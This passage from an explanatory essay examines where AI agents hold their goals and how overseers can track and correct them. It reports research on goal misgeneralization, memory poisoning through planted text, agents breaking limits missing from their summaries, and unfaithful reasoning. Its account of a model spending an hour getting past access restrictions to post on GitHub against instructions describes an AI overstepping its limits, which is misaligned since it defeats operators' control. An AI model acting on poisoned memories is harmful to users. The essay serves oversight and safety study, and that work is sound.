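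Liu and colleagues then had one agent check itself before every action. The underlying model used the screen and the recent actions to check four things: whether the agent was repeating itself, whether its last action had worked, whether something was in the way, and whether it was still on the right path. If the check found a problem, the agent got a few steps to fix it. Failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them.

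With 116 tasks, either drop could be chance, and the check also catches errors unrelated to goals. But the drops came without any training to make the agent err less often. The agent only had more opportunities to notice that something had gone wrong.

### When an agent has learned to follow the cue

A policy may have learned to pursue the cue itself, rather than use it as a sign of the goal as assumed so far, because the two always went together in training. Better memory won't help in this case, which is called cue capture.

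In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

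To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something different, since its estimate peaked just before the wall.

In a related game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, treating a display of what it was already carrying as more keys to collect.

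The agents in these experiments chose each action from the current image and had no memory that could fade. They had never learned the intended goal, but this became visible only when the cue and the goal were separated.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Other games need more such levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training still taught the mouse to go to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, having it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough.

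They also prove why rare exceptions may not be enough. Scale the reward so that no level is worth more than 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which following the cue gives a worse result than pursuing the goal. A policy that follows the cue does as well as possible on all other levels, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and

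α ≤ ε,

then training may settle on the policy that follows the cue.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training the agent more on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that always runs to the corner does worst where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels. In the corner maze, this method worked even when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. It was less reliable with keys and chests, where one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible result badly.

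Newer robot policies have the same weakness, even though they also receive a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of them in simulation to pick up a bowl from one of two places. In training, each task had its own camera angle. The researchers then gave the policies the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

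They also tested a remedy they call task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network learns to predict the task from the images alone, while the visual part of the policy learns to make that prediction harder. The policy then gets less reliable information about the task from the images, so it learns to rely more on the instruction.

| Robot policy | Followed the camera angle | Did the instructed task | Followed the angle after scrubbing | Did the instructed task after scrubbing |
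|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

These are averages over three training runs. All the policies trained on the same two tasks, so the data alone can't explain the differences. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle but usually failed, which shows that a policy can ignore a misleading cue without pursuing the goal. Scrubbing failed in one of the three runs with π0.5, and also lowered that policy's success on ordinary, uncrossed trials from 66% to 45%.

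Gerigk and colleagues tested SmolVLA-V1 on a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour predicted the side in training, the model followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a towel in the background also predicted the side, it followed these cues in every crossed trial. The researchers trained each version only once for this experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain.

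An ordinary test would miss much of this. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the objects on the table were nearly enough to identify the task.

A written instruction can also be a misleading cue. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot policies that respond to an instruction by repeating a familiar movement or going to a familiar location from training, instead of acting on what the camera shows. So cue capture comes from training, and keeping the goal in words doesn't remove it.

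It is hard to tell from behaviour whether Lumine turned back at the wall because of forgetting or cue capture. The ByteDance team blames its short memory. But cue capture is also plausible, because heading for the marker is nearly always right in recordings of people playing, and a clip of up to four seconds from the middle of a detour may not show the wall that explains it. Adding "the direct path is blocked" to Lumine's note would help separate the two explanations. If Lumine then completed the detour, it had lacked information. If it still turned back, it was probably following the marker regardless.

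### When someone else changes the surroundings

A cue can also mislead because someone has changed it. Suppose two coding agents share a to-do list, and one ticks off "run the tests" after testing its own half of the program. The other takes the tick to mean that the whole program has been tested, so it skips its own tests. Neither agent misremembered its goal. Unfinished work can mislead in the same way, as when a new fund manager takes over a portfolio full of the wrong stocks.

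In most tests of agents, only the agent changes the environment. *ENVS* (2026) describes a set of desktop tasks with a simulated second user, who takes notes, opens folders and occasionally moves a window while the agent works. These disturbances are harmless by design and never make a task impossible. They test whether an agent can cope with a changing screen, which is easier than coping with a file that now contains the wrong instructions.

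*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) studied the effects of deliberate false information. Its agents did office work, travel booking, banking and messaging over many sessions. Each session began with an empty context window, to which one of five memory systems added stored information that seemed relevant. The researchers planted a single misleading text in something the agent read during its first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions.

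With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the planted text affected at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, and 8% to 21% of all later tasks. Four of the five systems stored some form of the text nearly every time. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved it. When they did, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of cases or fewer, so an agent doesn't always pursue a false goal in its memory.

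The planted text could also spread to new memories. When an agent acted on it, the memory system might record the action, and that record could make the false instruction look like an established practice. In 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material, at least some of it came from memories written after the original.

This kind of corruption is worse than a random slip in the loss-and-recovery model because the planted text stays in memory, so an agent may finish one session correctly and lose its goal again in the next. The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The planted text then competed with more material and influenced at most about 5% of later tasks.

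An agent can also write misleading text for itself. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a December 2026 article by the consulting firm Convective, recounts an OpenAI report about an unreleased model that occasionally put odd instructions into its own summaries during training. After compaction, the model ignored an instruction to disregard its developers. But it followed one that looked like an ordinary requirement, limiting its answer to 30 words and ruling out tools, so it gave a short refusal to a medical research task. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, linked them partly to a bug and found none in the final training run.

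### Rereading a sign and recopying a note

The main argument that the environment steadies goals is that an agent can reread a goal stored there. Suppose an agent rewrites its goal from the previous copy at every step, with a 0.01 probability of garbling it each time. Errors carry forward, so the probability that the goal is still intact after 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the agent instead reads the goal from a sign that nobody changes, and misreads it equally often, each misreading lasts only one step because the agent then rereads the original. In the model, r is 0.99, and the agent is on goal 99% of the time however long it works.

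A standing instruction in the prompt has the same advantage, as long as the harness keeps it there word for word. The advantage therefore comes from leaving the original in place, wherever it is. A sign in the environment can also outlast a full context window or a restart, and it can change as the task advances, as when the game moves Lumine's marker to follow the story. Other people can see the sign and correct it.

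The case against rereading is that it brings an agent back to the cue whether or not the cue is right. Suppose an agent turns back towards the marker with probability 0.5 at every step. In open country, it recovers quickly from any distraction. But if getting round a wall takes ten steps without turning back, the agent completes the detour only about once in 1,000 attempts. Lumine's marker kept it on the storyline for hours but also repeatedly brought it back to the wall.

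None of these studies compares how far agents drift when the same goal is held in the context window and when it is held in the environment. Martin and colleagues compared the same task with and without a visible path, but they measured how much capacity the agents needed. The crossed trials with robots show whether a cue or an instruction prevails when the two conflict, but not how long each keeps its influence. A direct test could adapt the stock-trading task by putting the goal in the system prompt for one group of agents and in a file that agents have to open for the other. It would need to count losses and recoveries separately, because a goal in a file might be easier both to lose and to find again.

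### What makes a goal in the environment stable

Without such a test, we can't say in general which of the two places keeps goals more stable. But the failures above suggest four conditions under which a goal held in the environment is likely to stay stable.

One is how long a sign lasts. It has to remain until the agent has finished with it, but the markers over the three search areas disappeared as soon as Lumine arrived. A sign also shouldn't remain after the reason for it is gone, as the traveller's cross would if someone opened the gate.

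Uniqueness matters because an agent has to guess when a sign could mean several things. With three identical markers, Lumine had no reason to stay with the one it had chosen. In CoinRun the ambiguity was in training, where aiming for the coin, the wall or the right-hand side of the level all produced the same behaviour. A developer can look for situations where the sign is present but the goal is elsewhere, and make sure training includes enough of them.

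Visibility limits how fast an agent can recover, since it can't return to a goal it doesn't see. The entry in Lumine's quest menu was durable and unambiguous, but it was useless for two hours. Suppose an agent loses its goal with probability 0.01 per step and recovers only when it opens a file containing the goal. It is on goal about 63% of the time if it opens the file every 100 steps, and about 96% if it opens it every 10.

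The last condition is who can change the stored goal. Only the game can move Lumine's marker, although the agent can switch it off. Many people and programs may be able to edit a shared file, and any of them can introduce a false goal or correct one. An agent that stores what it reads gives some of this power to anyone whose text reaches it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text gets into an agent's memory, and finds that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. Frequent rereading helps an agent recover a goal only if the agent or its harness can also control changes to the stored text.

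## Whether goals held outside the agent are harder to oversee

The people responsible for an agent also need access to its goal. Suppose the cook with the one-minute memory has an employer who wants to know what he is making and to be able to stop him. She won't learn much by asking him what he set out to do, but she can read the recipe and his slip of paper, look into the pot, and write on the slip herself.

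An overseer needs to know whether she can find the agent's goal, whether she can read it, whether it drives what the agent does, and whether she can change it. The table applies these questions to a checklist in a file (like StateAct's), a thought that the agent overwrites every few seconds (like Lumine's), and an on-screen cue (like the golden marker).

| | Checklist in a file | Thought overwritten every few seconds | On-screen cue |
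|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person find the goal? | Yes, in one known place | Only if the software keeps a log | They can find the cue, but its meaning for the agent is in the weights |
| Can they read it? | Yes | Yes, but Lumine writes over 600 an hour, mostly about the next errand | No, they have to infer it from behaviour |
| Does it drive behaviour? | Partly, though the agent may have habits that happen to match it | Partly, and less where the scene already suggests what to do | Often strongly, though the agent may pursue the cue instead of the goal |
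| Can they change it? | Yes, if the harness shows the agent the new version | Yes, until the next thought | They can move the cue, but changing its meaning takes training |

### What a readable goal offers, and what it leaves out

A person can read a checklist in seconds, but to find out what goal VPT had learned for "collect logs", researchers had to stage a scene with a villager under some leaves. People can also keep old copies of a file and see when an entry changed. The studies of compaction counted lost constraints by comparing the user's message with the summary, which was possible only because both were text. Correcting a file is also quick, whereas changing a goal in the weights takes more training.

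A written plan also gives users something to compare the agent's behaviour with. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of agent failures. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and departed from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user, in 11.5%. These percentages cover only problems that people noticed and reported, so they don't show how often agents fail in these ways.

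The counterargument is that an overseer may be able to read only part of the goal. Lumine's goal is spread across its weights, its latest thought, and the game's quest menu and marker. Someone who reads only one of these can easily misjudge what the agent is trying to do.

Omissions from an agent's notes are especially hard to spot. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models legitimate tasks in 16 kinds of simulated work, such as sorting email and releasing software. In some runs, the summary of earlier work kept the task but left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Agents could always finish the task without breaking those limits. In the main experiment, they broke them in 55% of runs where the summary omitted the limits and a tool for breaking them was available. In a further comparison, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary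 omitted them and in none when it kept them.

An overseer who read one of the defective summaries would have found the right task and an accurate account of progress. She would have had to compare the summary with the original limits to notice that they were missing. Ying and colleagues left the limits out on purpose, so their percentages don't measure how often summaries omit limits in practice.

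A transcript can also be unintelligible without the state of the world. A log entry recording a click at a certain point on the screen means little to someone who can't see what was there. Even a screenshot may not be enough, because a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number, as Yang and colleagues point out in their work on StateAct.

The amount of text is another difficulty. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, describe transcripts of runs lasting hours or days as long, messy and not designed for people to read. They listed 120 kinds of behaviour, grouped under ten broad actions such as planning and retrieving, and built software that labels transcripts with them. When a language model and a person each sorted descriptions of agent behaviour into the ten actions, they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is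 chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such labels can help an overseer find the part of a transcript worth reading. But they describe what the agent did at each point, so they may not reveal a run that goes wrong through a series of ordinary-looking actions.

### Watching the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this happened inside the company. A model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

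In one case, the model had an instruction to post its results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. An overseer could have read both instructions in plain text and still not known which one the model would follow.

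Many safeguards judge one action at a time and either block it or ask the user for approval. OpenAI concluded that this was not enough, because every step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

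At the same time, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained this model to remember them better.

The monitor tracks what the agent's actions are leading to, so it doesn't require information about where the goal is stored. This is useful when the written goal doesn't indicate what the agent will do. In the October case, for instance, an agent switched tasks after compaction even though its summary was correct.

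OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

The results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. "Low severity" also depended partly on luck. One missed action, a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, did no damage because it timed out.

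The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected that the monitor mostly catches attempts without removing the motive for them. He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause. OpenAI's own account gives his doubt some support. In another incident, the model openly wrote that it was getting around a restriction, so it had not forgotten the restriction. Better memory for instructions would help when the model forgets a limit, but may do little when the model remembers it and overrides it.

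### Checking the result instead of the agent's account

An overseer can also ignore what the agent writes and inspect what it has produced. StateAct does this with a separate check that starts when the agent declares a task finished. The checking model receives the user's exact instruction and can read, but not edit, files and application data. It doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for thinking the task is finished, so a persuasive account can't affect its verdict.

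The check must independently find the result in the place the instruction refers to. It rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. If something is missing, the agent gets a description of it and goes back to work, up to three times.

In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only 8, and the check caught this. The agent had kept the right goal but was wrong about its progress.

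The check is much worse at detecting incorrect saved values. Of the 108 tasks, 105 reached the check. The table compares its final verdicts with the benchmark's grading.

| | Task fully correct | Task not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Check rejected it | 1 | 8 |

A rejection was nearly always justified, but a pass was very weak evidence that a task was fully correct. Of the 96 tasks that passed, 28 (29%) were fully correct, compared with 29 of all 105 tasks (28%). The table shows only the final verdict on each task, so it omits earlier rejections. The check sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of those ended up fully correct.

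Yang and colleagues explain that the checking model works from the same sources as the agent and tends to interpret them the same way. If the agent takes a figure from the wrong line of a report because the instruction is easy to misread, the checker may well take it from the same line. Only 14 of the 68 wrong passes involved something missing or misplaced that the check could have caught.

A checker that shares the agent's misreading of the instruction will approve a substitute goal, which is a serious limitation for overseeing goals. A check on the finished result is also not meant to detect what else the agent did along the way, such as emailing a contract to someone outside the company. Ying and colleagues looked for such actions separately by having their simulated environment record every unauthorised effect. This was possible because they had listed the allowed actions in advance.

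### Whether written thoughts and notes drive behaviour

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Lumine did better with thoughts than without them, so its thoughts are probably functional, but that alone doesn't make them faithful.

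Foutter and colleagues compared versions of a driving model from before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 scenes. The later version often predicted a better path even when its written reasoning had not improved, and sometimes when the reasoning had got worse. An annotator judged the reasoning by whether it fitted the scene, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about what caused the model's choices.

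The more direct method is to edit the text and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with a simulated robot arm whose policy writes a new thought every ten steps, much as Lumine does. They replaced object names in either the instruction or the thought, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts at ten tasks.

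| Instruction | Thought | Did the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Edited to name the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The policy's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct thought raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the thought influences the robot's behavior. The thought doesn't fully determine that behavior, because success stayed 38 points below normal. The researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The gap may come from the wrong instruction, from the conflict between the two texts, or from the way they inserted the thought.

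All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the picture which one to do. In another set of tasks, where the scene largely determines the task, putting the wrong object into the thought lowered performance by only 4.7 points. By the same logic, an edit to Lumine's thought might change its behavior a lot in an empty field but very little when the golden marker is in view.

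Evidence on notes that agents keep from one task to the next is similarly mixed. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that store lessons from earlier tasks. In one system whose agents had only these lessons, deleting them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols made hardly any difference. The benefit apparently didn't come from what the notes said. But when agents had full records of earlier successes, tampering with those records usually hurt performance noticeably.

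Agents do follow some notes closely, however. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) gave five models wrong but plausible advice about web tasks, worded as dos and don'ts that referred to real parts of the page. The models took the first recommended step in 63% to 72% of cases. The researchers had picked tasks on which advice was known to affect the outcome, so the effect might be weaker on other tasks.

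The difference may be how specific the notes were. A note that names a particular button or states a rule the model can't learn elsewhere gives it something to act on, while a vague lesson like "check your work carefully" adds little to what it already does. That would also explain why GLM-5.1 stopped emailing outsiders and breaking other rules as soon as Chen put the missing rule back into its summary.

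An agent whose actions match its plan may not be following the plan. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues ran a coding agent with four models, with and without a written plan for fixing bugs. Without the plan, the models fell back on routines from their training, which overlapped with the plan to varying degrees. They also solved fewer problems, so the plan had some influence, and they departed from it less when it was repeated every five steps. But an overseer who sees the agent test its repair, as planned, can't tell whether it would have done so without the plan.

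A model's reasoning may be least informative about influences that come from the environment. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with information about the user's views, putting the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. Among the answers that matched the user's views, they counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

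Every model recorded this less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. An agent that reads its goal from files and screens also receives that goal through tools, though adopting a goal is different from adapting an answer to someone's opinions.

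An overseer who reads only an agent's closing report may miss influences that appear in its thinking. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) searched for keywords showing that a model had noticed a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers.

### Making a correction last

Suppose the employer decides that the soup needs no more salt. If she tells the cook, he forgets within a minute. If she writes it on his slip of paper, he may leave it out when he next rewrites the slip. Her best option is to write it in the recipe, which he reads all the time and never rewrites.

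Chen tested the equivalent for language agents by putting the same company rules in different places before compaction. When a rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing user instruction, by 45 when it was in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it was in tool output.

Many users can't edit the system message, so anything they type goes into the part of the context that the harness later summarises. Asking for a better summary helps only somewhat. When Wang and colleagues specifically prompted the summariser to preserve constraints, it still kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats. Their separate list of constraints did much better.

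The three cases in the first table need different treatment. A new limit in StateAct's checklist would survive compaction because the harness shows the checklist again on every turn, but it would need protection from the agent's edits. Lumine has no place for a lasting correction, because a new goal in its objective slot would stay word for word for at most 20 seconds, and after that the agent would have only its own paraphrase. With an on-screen cue, a person can move the marker, but if cue capture has occurred, the agent will follow the marker wherever it goes.

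An agent may also fail to act on a correction it has seen. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist or similar working and then reach a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. In a grading task, for example, each checklist item was worth a set number of points. When the researchers changed the checklist and asked for the decision again, the models often failed to update their decision. They were generally worse at following edits that corrected a mistake than edits that introduced one, which is the opposite of what an overseer would want.

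The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the checklist to a program that worked out the result. The models were fairly old and the tasks short, but the remedy is sensible for agents too, because ordinary software can apply the rule when a decision follows from a list by a fixed rule.

A stop order is the clearest example. One failure Ying and colleagues looked for was an agent publishing a software release after a signal to stop. If the signal is only a line in the conversation, a summary can omit it, as it can any other limit. Having the harness stop giving the agent turns is safer because it works whether or not the agent remembers the order. The harness also has to stop any programs the agent has already started.

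Another problem is that text loses its source when an agent rewrites it. If a summary includes "the user has approved deletion", those are the agent's words, and the user may not have approved it. To help with this, a harness can store each limit and permission with its author, its date and a link to the original message. An overseer can then trace a suspicious entry, and the harness can give the user's instructions priority over text from a web page. In OpenAI's Slack case, such a record would have shown that one instruction came from the people running the model and the other from a public benchmark, but it would not have made the model treat them differently.

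Permissions also go out of date. An agent's note that it can delete emails may be accurate when written but wrong an hour later, after the user withdraws permission. The harness can avoid this problem by looking up the current permission just before the action instead of relying on the agent's notes. If the agent in the OpenClaw inbox incident had needed such a check for every deletion, the loss of "confirm before acting" from its summary would have mattered much less.

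In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents without their limits did no unauthorised harm when they had no tool for it. This is true almost by definition, but it is also a reason to check permissions in software, because an action that the harness blocks can't do damage, whatever the agent has forgotten. This works for limits that a program can test, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. It is much harder to apply to an instruction like "don't pester the customers", where each message may be acceptable on its own but sending twenty is the problem.
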